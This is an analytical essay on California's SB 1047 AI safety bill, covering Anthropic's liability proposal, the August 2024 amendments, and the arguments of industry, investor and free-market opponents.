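Suppose two laboratories release equally powerful models. One tests its model thoroughly for help with cyberattacks, and the other openly says it does very little testing. Under Anthropic's proposal, both would be obeying the law. The second laboratory could be liable for the damage if hackers used its model to black out a city and the first laboratory's tests would have caught the problem. Without a disaster, the state could not act against the second laboratory's thin safety plan unless the danger became imminent.

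This rule is market-friendly and also close to a negligence standard. Anthropic described the bill as mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law" for AI models. Courts would not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used its laptop to plan an attack, because the maker could not realistically have prevented it. Anthropic argued that an AI model, unlike a laptop, can in principle learn to refuse, so those who train one should have a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

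### Why Anthropic opposed enforcement before harm

Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew what a good safety plan looked like. As evidence, it said that its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting and refining its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. If the state had fixed the contents of such plans in 2024, it might have required useless precautions, and companies might have kept following them after better ones were available.

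It also expressed doubt that officials would do better. The July version of the bill gave the Frontier Model Division and the Attorney General a say over standards, though neither had built a frontier model. Under liability, by contrast, developers could change their methods as they learned more.

Anthropic's product launch is good evidence against detailed rules, but it less clearly supports liability. If the people who wrote a policy found it ambiguous, a jury would too, and the jury would be reading it after a disaster, when the missing precaution looks obvious. Anthropic also stood to gain from its proposal. It had already published a safety plan, so a duty to publish one would have burdened it less than a competitor that had not.

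### The objection that liability comes too late

Anthropic's proposal had the usual weakness of liability, which is that a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and it did not require insurance to cover that risk.

Even a solvent developer will be only as careful as its own estimate of the risk suggests. If releasing a model carries a 2% chance of a $500 million disaster, the expected harm is $10 million, so a $4 million safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying. But a developer that puts the chance at 0.1% expects to lose only $500,000, and it will skip the safeguard. If the disaster then happens, a court can make the developer pay, but only after the harm is done.

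Anthropic presented this freedom as an advantage, writing that its proposal should appeal to honest sceptics because they could decline, "at their own peril", to guard against risks they did not believe in. But a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

The exception for imminent catastrophes partly answers the objection, because it would have let the state step in at the last moment. But the state might have struggled to find out about the danger. Anthropic wanted to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days and to limit the whistleblower rules to false statements and failures to follow the company's plan. An employee who thought the company was faithfully following a dangerously weak plan would then have had no protection under the bill for telling the Attorney General.

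Earlier enforcement prevents a disaster only if officials can recognise an inadequate plan. In 2024 very few people could, and most of them worked for the companies. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends a good deal on whether it seems worse for an official to block a safe model, which delays its benefits, or for a developer to release a dangerous one, which may cause deaths. Anthropic thought both mistakes were serious, so it wanted liability rather than no law at all.

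### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

The August amendments adopted many of Anthropic's requests, though often only in part.

| Request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No division, but a state agency takes over some of its powers | Adopted |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | No mention of either | Adopted |
| Remove uniform pricing | No pricing rules | Adopted |
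| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care | One of four factors | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the division | Published, with a copy to the Attorney General | Adopted |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million floor, with no 10% test | Partly adopted |
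| Relax the demand for exact, repeatable tests stated before training | Records due before release, still detailed enough to repeat | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion with secure storage of a few copies | Deletion not named, and no substitute | Partly adopted |
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to dishonesty, missing or ignored plans, and imminent catastrophe | Most fines need harm or imminent risk, but injunctions do not | Partly adopted |
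| Leave the plan's contents to the company | Nine required elements | Refused |
| Remove customer-identity rules for computing clusters | Kept | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | Refused |
| Remove the catch-all for other grave harms | Kept | Refused |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from critical harm | No exclusion | Refused |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules | Employees may still report unreasonable risks from any model | Refused |

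The missing 10% test would have mattered most for expensive models. If a developer had spent $1 billion on the original model, Anthropic's wording would have let another company spend up to $100 million on fine-tuning before becoming responsible for the result. Under the final text, at the illustrative price used earlier, that company would have become responsible at $30 million.

Anthropic's argument that the customer-identity rules duplicated "existing federal requirements" was weaker than it sounded. The US Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not adopted the rule by July, and the proposal did not cover American customers. Anthropic also argued from experience that a 72-hour deadline for incident reports would distract the people dealing with the incident. That is plausible for a confusing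 technical failure but less persuasive for stolen weights, since a thief could do a lot with a model in 15 days.

The arguments for and against keeping the catch-all category of harms were more evenly balanced. Anthropic called it vague, and a developer could not have tested its model for harms that nobody had listed. But without it, a company whose model caused an unforeseen kind of disaster could have argued that the bill did not apply.

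### The letter of 21 August

Once the amended text was available, Anthropic wrote again, this time to Newsom, in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic (2024) said the new bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. This fell short of an endorsement, consistent with Anthropic's warning in its July letter that it might not support a bill that adopted only some of its requests. LegiScan lists one more set of amendments on 22 August, so Anthropic was commenting on the second-to-last amended version.

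Anthropic most valued the duty to publish a plan and be honest about it. It noted that some companies still had no such plan and that others had been vague about theirs. It also thought that tying liability to the plan's quality would push companies to invest in safety research. It expected the cost of compliance to be manageable for companies like itself.

Two parts of the bill still worried Anthropic. The first was that auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care, under binding rules from a state agency. Anthropic did not expect this to bring back the old pre-harm enforcement, but it found the wording ambiguous enough to be concerned. The second was the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm, which Anthropic called "a vector for overreach". This second worry was better founded, since an injunction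 could keep a model off the market, while an auditor could only write a critical report.

Anthropic thought serious misuse of AI could begin in as little as one to three years, and that best practices might be settled enough for prescriptive rules in as little as two to three. By that estimate, serious misuse could begin before anyone knew what to require. Anthropic recommended adaptable rules until best practices were settled, and named liability, private regulators and insurance as possible ways to give companies a reason to make their plans work.

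Anthropic also criticised how supporters had handled the bill. It argued that a law against catastrophic risk should impose only necessary burdens, because otherwise people will come to associate the whole subject with illogical rules. It believed SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because "the bill's proponents underrated this issue until very late in the process".

The uniform pricing rule supports this criticism. From February until August, the bill would have required developers selling access to covered models, and operators of computing clusters, to publish a uniform price schedule. The rule may have appealed to supporters worried about a few companies dominating the AI market, but it had no evident connection with bioweapons or cyberattacks. According to Calvin, Wiener removed it after startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences. By then the bill had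 passed the Senate and two Assembly committees with the rule in it, and businesses that would never have trained a covered model had a reason to oppose the bill over its effect on cloud prices.

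## Why most of the AI industry opposed the bill

Nine organisations, all trade associations, had registered against SB 1047 by its first committee hearing in April 2024. By 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed nineteen opponents, plus two that would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. The new opponents included the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members put up barriers around roadworks and were not going to train frontier models. Business groups in Sacramento often sign each other's letters, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how many companies the bill would have affected.

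### Companies, investors and academics

The large AI developers took slightly different positions. By July, Google opposed the bill unless it was amended, Meta had "concerns" and IBM opposed it outright, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic were each lobbying against the bill or belonged to trade groups that were, though members do not necessarily agree with everything their trade groups do.

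Meta and IBM also belonged to the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open models. Meta was the largest American company giving away the weights of its best models, so any rule that held developers responsible for copies they could no longer control would affect Meta more than OpenAI, which kept its weights private.

The loudest opponents were two investors, a16z and Y Combinator, which gives very young companies cash and advice in return for shares. Both said they were defending small firms against a bill that would protect the market leaders from competition. Transformer pointed out that both also owned stakes in OpenAI, and that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill, which is hard to explain if the bill benefited Big Tech.

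Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had reason to worry about the bill's effect on startups. Most of a16z's companies would never have trained a model covered by the bill, but many startups build their products on open models that other companies paid to train. If Meta had stopped releasing its model weights because of SB 1047, those startups would have lost a source of free models, even though the bill didn't apply to the startups themselves.

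The well-known academics Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng also opposed the bill, as did Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Lovely noted in *Lies and deception* that a16z had invested in Li's new $1 billion AI company and that Li did not mention this in her Fortune article against the bill. That is a reason to read her article carefully, but it does not make her arguments wrong.

### Supporters within the field

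Hinton and Bengio were the bill's most eminent scientific supporters. LeCun, who opposed it, had shared the Turing Award with them, so legislators who wanted to defer to experts had to choose between them. Wiener seems to have been surprised by how bitter the argument became. He told Fortune in July, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

Some employees disagreed with their employers. Lovely reported that more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported the bill. They were a small minority of the companies' staff, but they supported it even though many AI employees own shares in their companies and would have gained nothing from extra costs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was a prominent critic of the company. The Markup reported in *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) that existing law mainly protects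 whistleblowers who report illegal conduct, while SB 1047 would have protected someone like Kokotajlo if they reported a dangerous model.

Elon Musk was the most surprising supporter. On 26 August he wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. The bill might well have covered his company xAI, which was building one of the world's largest computing clusters. He was also suing OpenAI, which the bill would have burdened too.

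Supporters could have financial interests as well. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI models, and critics said it could profit from the bill's audits. Hendrycks announced in July that he would give up his stake.

### The lobbying campaign

a16z set up a website, stopsb1047.com, which claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and supplied a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, urged founders and engineers to phone their Assembly members. According to Lovely, a16z also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

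There is no public record of how much the industry spent on SB 1047. California requires organisations that lobby to report their total spending and the bills they worked on every quarter, but not how much they spent on each bill. The filings can show that a company lobbied on SB 1047, but any dollar figure for the campaign against the bill, or the campaign for it, is an estimate.

### Whether founders could go to jail

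About 140 AI startups signed a letter organised by Y Combinator in June, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The startups claimed that under SB 1047 developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

The claim rested on the clause that required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Senator Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z regarding Senate Bill 1047*, that it was "categorically false" because "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." He was right, and Brookings later listed the claim as one of four main misrepresentations of the bill.

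a16z defended a narrower version of the claim in its letter of 2 August. Andreessen Horowitz argued that executives would have to swear to judgements about how likely and how large a catastrophe might be, and could face prosecution if they left out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". But a prosecutor would have had to prove that the executive knew the statement was false, and leaving out a remote danger rarely shows that. a16z also complained that no software company had ever had to certify the risks of a product before putting it on sale. SB 1047 wouldn't have required that either, since the June amendments set the deadline at 30 days after a model's release.

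a16z was more convincing about what the lawyers would do. They would tell executives to list every conceivable risk, as companies do in their filings for investors, and the state would learn less from the result. Removing the perjury clause in August did not solve this problem, because executives still had to sign an assessment of the risks.

### Whether the bill covered startups

Midha, a partner at a16z, said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that the $100 million threshold was too unclear for small companies to apply. He asked whether it included researchers' salaries and the costs of buying data and collecting human feedback. The bill's 5 June text had already answered most of these questions by counting only the cost of computing.

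Midha also argued that the 10^26 threshold would soon cover small developers, because cheaper models would match the capabilities of the largest existing ones. The criticism was fair until Wiener deleted the performance test, two weeks before Midha's interview appeared. After that, a startup that matched a frontier model for $5 million would have had no duties under the bill.

Wiener's answer was that startups "aren't covered". In August, a16z offered three arguments to the contrary, and each needs separate treatment.

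It first said that early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. Its evidence was that several had *raised* more than $100 million. The threshold applied to the cost of computing for one model, whereas a company also spends the money it raises on staff, data and running its product.

a16z misread the bill when it said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties for a lightly modified copy fell on the original developer.

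a16z's last argument concerned fine-tuning, where the June and July texts had a compute threshold of 3×10^25 operations but no minimum cost. It warned that at least three existing models already exceeded that figure, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. But those were totals for training whole models from scratch. To become a developer, a startup would have had to use about that much computing just to *fine-tune* a model that was itself above 10^26 operations, and none of the three was. At the illustrative price used earlier, the fine-tuning would have cost $30 million.

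The gap a16z had found was real, because the Frontier Model Division could later have lowered the fine-tuning threshold. The text gave startups no permanent protection until Wiener added the $10 million floor in August, so Brookings was only partly fair in treating a16z's statement about fine-tuning as a misreading of the word "developer".

Some of the disagreement also came from the word "startup", which Wiener used for small companies. But a16z had invested in Mistral and xAI, young companies with enormous budgets, and either might have trained a model costing $100 million. So the claim that the bill would regulate startups was false for nearly all of them, but probably true for a few of the most valuable ones in a16z's portfolio.

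### Open models and the "kill switch"

In the spring, the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* read the bill as requiring developers to be able to halt their models "and all derivative models". The group objected that the developer of an open model could not do this once strangers had downloaded it.

Wiener replied that the phrase "kill switch" was "misleading" and that the bill had never required developers to control copies no longer in their possession. But in April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had read the bill as the AI Alliance did, writing that developers must have a "kill switch" able to stop a model and all its copies "on all computers and storage devices".

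Before the June amendments, the bill limited the shutdown duty to devices in the possession of the developer "or a person that operates a computing cluster". Many people who download an open model run it on a rented cluster, so a developer such as Meta could reasonably have wondered whether it had to be able to switch off a stranger's copy in Amazon's data centres.

The text of 20 June was better but still uneven. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "a covered model", without qualification, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Wiener told a16z that this made it "crystal clear" that the requirement applied only to models the developer controlled. a16z answered that the first phrase included every covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it, and Li repeated the kill-switch objection in Fortune a few days later. Wiener had the better reading, because an unmodified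 copy counted as a derivative, so the limit applied to it. Brookings nonetheless called the wording ambiguous and hesitated to describe Li's claim as a misrepresentation. In August, Wiener settled the matter by extending the words about control to covered models too.

a16z had another objection, that hackers could exploit a kill switch much as they exploit a backdoor in encryption. This would be a serious problem if developers had to build a secret command into the model itself. But since June the bill had let them build the capability into their hardware, and a company that runs a model on its own servers already needs to be able to turn the servers off.

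The shutdown dispute drew attention away from a harder problem for open models. A developer that released weights still had to take reasonable care to prevent people from using them to cause a catastrophe, and anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open model. A jury might decide that releasing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model was careless, whatever else the developer had done. Brookings acknowledged this but added that it mattered only to the extent that ordinary negligence law did not already have the same effect.

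The AI Alliance argued that openness makes models safer because outsiders can find and report their flaws. That is often true of software, where a developer can send everyone a repaired version. But if an open model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, a repaired version does not help much, since an attacker can keep using the old one. Supporters and opponents both understood that the bill gave open models no general exemption from its duties, but they disagreed about whether it should.

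### Responsibility for other people's misuse

Midha made the broadest claim about liability when he said the bill held developers "responsible for any misuse of their models". He added that they would have to prove their models "can't possibly" help with any of the listed harms. No version required this, and the June text expressly said developers did not need to be certain.

Critics who relied on older drafts made similar mistakes. On 6 August the National Venture Capital Association told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. NVCA (2024) quoted a test that Wiener had removed from the bill two months earlier. The letter also placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, though the bill had moved it elsewhere in June.

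The bill's defenders were sometimes careless too, and their corrections made it sound milder than it was. Lovely wrote that it "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'", although the early drafts contained the phrase that NVCA quoted. Wiener told a16z and Y Combinator that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "if a catastrophe then occurs". But the June text, current when he wrote, also allowed fines for violations that had harmed nobody, and court orders when a danger was imminent. Brookings made a smaller error about the final text, writing that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened, which overlooked injunctions.

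Exaggeration aside, the dispute raised the question of whether to blame the AI or the person who used it, which Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* identified as running through the whole debate. Midha compared the bill to making car manufacturers pay for every accident involving a car that its driver had modified, a comparison that works better for some modifications than for others.

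Suppose a developer releases an open model that refuses to help with biological weapons, and someone removes the refusals for a few dollars. The developer could easily have foreseen that, and it is reasonable to ask before release what the model can do without its refusals. Now suppose another company spends $20 million training the same model on specialised virology data. Most of the new danger comes from the second company's work, but at the illustrative price it has used only 2×10^25 operations, too few to make it a developer under the bill, so the original developer keeps the duties. The Assembly committee's staff had raised this problem in June.

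This was the opponents' best objection to the bill's substance. The August amendments weakened it by adopting the reasonable-care standard and by requiring that the model have "materially" enabled the harm, but they still gave the second company no safety duties.

Midha proposed "zero liability at the model layer". This would have been much lighter than existing law, since negligence law already applies to developers. Anyone who held that position would have found every version of SB 1047 heavy, even one that only restated existing law.

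### Whether companies would leave California

Y Combinator warned in its letter that companies outside California would be "free from this burden", giving those in the state a "massive incentive" to move. Wiener dismissed the alternatives, saying "Miami and Austin are not a thing." He replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so a company could avoid it only by giving up the world's fifth-largest economy.

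The bill's text did not contain the words "doing business in California" and, as a16z pointed out, it defined a developer without mentioning the state. a16z drew two objections from this that are hard to reconcile: that the bill required no connection to California, and that courts would presume it did not apply to conduct elsewhere, so developers could avoid it by moving.

The second conclusion is plausible for part of the bill. If a company trained a model in Texas, a court might have hesitated to enforce California's rules about what the company did there before training. The ban on making a dangerous model available is different, because a company that offers a model to Californians does so in California, even if it has moved its engineers to Texas.

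As evidence that companies do leave California, a16z noted that Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. These moves and job losses predated SB 1047 and had many causes. California still seemed attractive despite its taxes and privacy laws, since more than 850 AI startups there had raised $31 billion in 2024 by early August, according to NVCA.

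Developers were more likely to withhold a product from California than to leave the state. a16z mentioned that Apple and Meta had recently kept some AI features out of the European Union because of EU regulations. A developer that feared an injunction might have done the same in California, at least for a while. But it would have given up many customers, and many of its employees would have been unable to use the model. The bill never took effect, so nobody can say whether any company would have tried this.

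### a16z's constitutional arguments

a16z also argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because it interfered with trade between the states. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike can still be invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. a16z called the burdens "tremendous" and the benefits "essentially nil".

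It supported this with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which a majority of the justices agreed that the *Pike* test still applied. But the pork producers lost that case. The Court let stand California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. SB 1047 treated laboratories in San Francisco and Seattle the same, so a challenger would have faced a similar difficulty.

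The claim that SB 1047 would have no benefits depended on existing criminal law. Making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks is already a federal crime, and a16z thought a special law for AI would add little. But those laws punish the attacker and do not require a developer to protect its weights from thieves or test whether its model can help an amateur. The threat of punishment also does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. The bill would have had no benefits only if its precautions would not have worked or the danger was imaginary.

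The argument that the bill was vague was also uneven. a16z complained that the definition of artificial intelligence used undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments" and might cover "ordinary tools". The definition was broad, but ordinary tools do not take $100 million of computing to train. a16z had a stronger case against "reasonable assurance", which the bill explained only by what it did not mean.

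DeepLearning.AI, the education company that Ng founded, made a related complaint. Its article *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* asked how developers could choose protections "appropriate in light of the risks" when leading researchers disagreed about what the risks were. Courts apply words like "appropriate" and "reasonable" to businesses all the time, so such wording would probably not have made the law unconstitutional. But the practical worry was sound, and it applied to the final text too.

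### What the August amendments answered

Wiener wrote on 1 July that neither a16z nor Y Combinator had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, although he had asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023. The August amendments nevertheless addressed several of their complaints, partly because Anthropic had raised some of the same ones.

| Objection | Change in August | Was it met? |
|---|---|---|
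| Executives could face perjury charges | Perjury clause removed | Yes |
| Fine-tuning had no minimum cost | $10 million floor | Yes |
| The shutdown duty might reach released copies | Limited to models the developer controls | Yes |
| "Reasonable assurance" had no settled meaning | Replaced by reasonable care | Mostly |
| A new state office could extend the law to startups | Office removed and cost floors fixed, but an agency and a board keep some powers | Mostly |
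| The original developer answers for others' fine-tuning | Reasonable care, and the model must materially enable the harm | Partly |
| Open models need their own exceptions | None | No |
| The state should regulate uses of AI, not models | None | No |
| Congress should regulate frontier AI | None | No |

The objections Wiener addressed were mostly about drafting, while addressing the others would have changed the bill's purpose. For example, a law that regulated only the uses of AI could have punished someone who used a model to attack a power grid, but it would not have required the developer to test the model first.

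### What opponents said afterwards

The amendments won over few opponents. Martin Casado, another a16z partner, dismissed them as "window dressing". OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, six days after the Appropriations Committee approved the amendments.

OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier AI was a matter of national security and that the federal government should regulate it. It said that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with chemical and biological threats, and that states would weaken those agencies by competing for the same few experts. It also warned that engineers would leave California, and suggested that states keep to subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. It did not repeat the claims about jail, startups or kill switches.

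Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill" (PYMNTS, *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). This was nearly true. OpenAI objected to giving the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models responsibility for such dangers, but did not say that any safety duty was too strict. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but said he doubted that it would.

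CalChamber had already made the federal argument in April, when it described AI safety as an issue that was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level" and its coalition warned of a "patchwork" of state laws. NVCA used the same word in August. The trade groups had several objections from the start, and this one became more prominent as Wiener dealt with the others. It was also the one objection that no amendment could meet, because a state legislature cannot turn its bill into a federal law.

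OpenAI was right that the federal government has more expertise in weapons, but its case was weaker on what the government was doing about AI. President Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but a later president could revoke it. OpenAI also pointed to three bills it supported in Congress, which would have given legal backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, widened researchers' access to computing and paid for AI education. None of them would have made a developer liable for carelessness or stopped it from releasing a dangerous model. Congress also hadn't come close to creating the licensing agency that Altman had asked for in 2023.

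Some other opponents gave reasons that conflicted with OpenAI's position. The day after OpenAI's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements "premature" and said they duplicated federal work, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). When the Assembly passed the bill, a director of the Chamber of Progress said that legislators were acting on "science fiction fantasies", in the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. In June, Midha of a16z had called worries about AI safety "largely science fiction". Both groups doubted that there was much catastrophic risk to regulate. OpenAI said it supported the bill's focus on developing frontier models safely, but it wanted the federal government to regulate them.

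## Why libertarian and free-market groups opposed a liability rule

Free-market think tanks did not train AI models, so SB 1047 would have cost them nothing directly. Their opposition also looks odd in principle, because economists who distrust regulators often recommend lawsuits instead, which leave a firm free to work as it likes but make it pay if it carelessly hurts someone. By late August 2024 the bill had moved some way towards that idea, with an ordinary negligence standard and no Frontier Model Division, but most of the free-market organisations that spoke about it still wanted a veto.

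Not all of these groups disliked liability. The day after the veto, the R Street Institute's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* called the combination of targeted regulation and tort liability "the superior way to address AI concerns". The opposition arose partly because SB 1047 was more than a liability rule, and much of the criticism concerned its paperwork and officials. But several critics objected to the liability too. Some would even have kept the bill's testing or disclosure duties and dropped the liability, the reverse of what one would expect from the usual free-market argument.

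### The June coalition letter

Ten people signed the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, including Adam Thierer of R Street, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, according to the copy from the International Center for Law & Economics. Nobody signed from the Cato Institute, probably the best-known libertarian think tank. The letter mentions both the $100 million threshold, which Wiener added on 5 June, and the limited duty exemption, which was gone from the text of 20 June, so it addressed a version that was current for about two weeks.

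The signatories first objected that the exemption wrote into law the precautionary principle, the idea that people should show a new technology is safe before anyone uses it. The exemption did set a precautionary test, but it didn't require the "guarantee" they described. *The California Approach*, from the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation, exaggerated further, saying developers had to assure the state that there was "zero possibility" of a hazardous capability.

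Their second complaint was cost, because developers would have had to follow safety guidance from several sources and pay fees to support the Division. California's budget also depends heavily on taxing capital gains, and the signatories argued that the state would lose revenue it could not spare if even a few successful startups moved away.

The third and most original complaint was about the threshold. Suppose a company spends $110 million on computing to train a model, and six months later prices have fallen by a fifth. A rival could then do the same training run for $88 million and file nothing, while the first company would have to keep filing statements for as long as it used its model. The signatories called this "nonsensical", and the final text did not fix it. But the earlier drafts, which would have covered both companies, had drawn complaints too. The signatories also expected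 the Division to investigate companies' finances to check that they were below the threshold, although the bill gave it no express power to inspect those finances.

Finally, they argued that the bill was incompatible with open-source practice. They accepted that it would not ban any existing open model, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. They also pointed out that safety researchers rely on open models to study how AI works.

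Later amendments addressed more than half of this letter's objections. Amendments in June removed the exemption and the compulsory guidance, and those in August removed the Division, its fees and the perjury clause. The threshold and the open-source problem remained. Chilson, Melugin and a third signatory, Taylor Barkley, still signed a later *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto. A fourth signatory of the first letter, Daniel Castro, welcomed the veto in ITIF's *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), saying that the safety measures lacked a basis in evidence.

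The R Street Institute joined seven other groups in a second letter on 27 August. This time the groups acknowledged that supporters had amended the bill "in good faith", but said no amendment could fix its main fault, that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". They objected to the reasonable-care standard itself, because developers cannot control what other people do with their products. Injunctions, which worried Anthropic a good deal, appeared in neither coalition letter.

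The August letter also called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited a study concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently. That was weak evidence against this bill, since a person could misuse a model to design a weapon even if the model couldn't learn new skills on its own. The groups also complained that lawmakers had cut CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, to a feasibility study. Free-market groups don't usually support state enterprises, but this coalition also included the Bay Area Council and Chamber of Progress.

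### Rules for models or rules for uses

The August letter's main objection, that the bill regulated models instead of misuse, appears in nearly every free-market statement on SB 1047. *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, quoted Andrew Ng's objection that the bill regulated "AI technology instead of AI applications". *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, in the newsletter From the New World, reprinted Ng's analogy with an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that making motor makers pay for every harmful use might reduce the number of guided bombs, but would also mean no one made blenders.

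The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology group, argued that if a hacker fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3 to write malicious code, the hacker is at fault. Its paper *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (2024) drew on a case from 2000, when a 15-year-old known as MafiaBoy knocked Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline with a home computer. Nobody thought Microsoft should pay for the damage. The paper gave estimates of that damage from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion, which suggests that the bill's $500 million threshold was less extreme than it sounded.

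These analogies are good arguments against a law that makes developers pay for all misuse, but weaker ones against SB 1047, under which liability depended on whether the developer had been careless and whether its model had materially enabled the harm. MafiaBoy's targets were shopping and news sites, so a court might well have decided that they were not critical infrastructure. Unlike a model, a motor or the laptop in Anthropic's letter cannot be trained to refuse harmful requests, though refusals are less effective in an open model.

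R Street's alternative was to leave AI to agencies that already oversee particular products, such as aircraft, medicines and cars. This makes sense for an AI system that lands planes, because airlines already answer to the aviation regulator, but someone trying to make a nerve agent would not seek a regulator's approval. For deliberate misuse, regulating uses means relying on criminal law, and the bill's supporters doubted that would be enough.

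Regulating how AI is used can also be much more burdensome than regulating models. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who calls himself a classical liberal, made this point several times. By the summer he was at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and had become the bill's most detailed free-market critic. In late August he said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, that other Californian AI bills were worse. One of them, AB 2930, would by his account have required an electrician to write an impact study before using AI to draft bids for customers, while SB 1047 would have put no requirements on the electrician.

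Ball therefore proposed a third approach, which he called conduct-based regulation. Lawmakers would start from the laws that already govern how people behave and add to them only after experience had revealed a gap. He gave the example of malicious deepfakes, because only some states protect people's likenesses. He explained the idea in an October 2024 podcast, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). The approach suits harms that begin small and happen often, but waiting for experience of an engineered pandemic would mean acting too late. Part of Ball's reply to that objection was a forecast that Congress would act quickly once models did something frightening.

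He said on The Cognitive Revolution that rules for conduct, uses and models would probably all be necessary eventually. But he considered the first model-level law a radical step, however mild its terms, and compared it to "being a little bit pregnant". He wanted better evidence that AI would become very powerful within five or ten years before lawmakers took that step.

### Judges, juries and hindsight

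The trade association NetChoice, in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership*, called liability for misuse "a tax on creating", because higher legal risk makes products more expensive to build. The tax comparison fits strict liability better than negligence, under which a careful developer should owe nothing. But it also fits negligence if developers can't tell what counts as careful, because then even careful developers have to budget for losing lawsuits.

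Ball had raised this uncertainty from the beginning. *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2024, described an experiment with GPT-4. Posing as the IT director of a wastewater plant and writing in broken English, he asked the model for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. It wrote one, and a hacker could have added a malicious link. Ball asked how a developer could rule out such misuse without knowing how well every water plant in the country had trained its staff.

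The email would probably not have counted under the February draft, which covered only harms that were significantly harder to cause without such a model, and people wrote convincing phishing emails long before GPT-4. But Ball was right that a model's danger depends partly on its targets' defences, which the developer cannot inspect. He made the point again in April in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), asking whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had first had to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

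By August the guarantee argument was out of date, and Ball had a better one. He imagined a cyberattack after which investigators learn that the attacker used GPT-4 but can't recover the conversations. An ambitious California prosecutor sues anyway. One judge has to decide, on incomplete facts, what "materially enabled" means, and that decision becomes the standard for every developer in the country. The bill's four factors for judging reasonable care would not have helped much, because they concerned the developer's conduct and Ball was worried about causation.

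After the veto, Ball studied the history of American liability law and came to distrust it more. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* describes how judges and scholars in the mid-twentieth century extended strict liability to manufactured products, hoping for a "race to the top" on safety. By his account, the results included vaccine makers leaving the market, medical malpractice premiums rising by 30% a year around 1980, and towns removing diving boards from their swimming pools.

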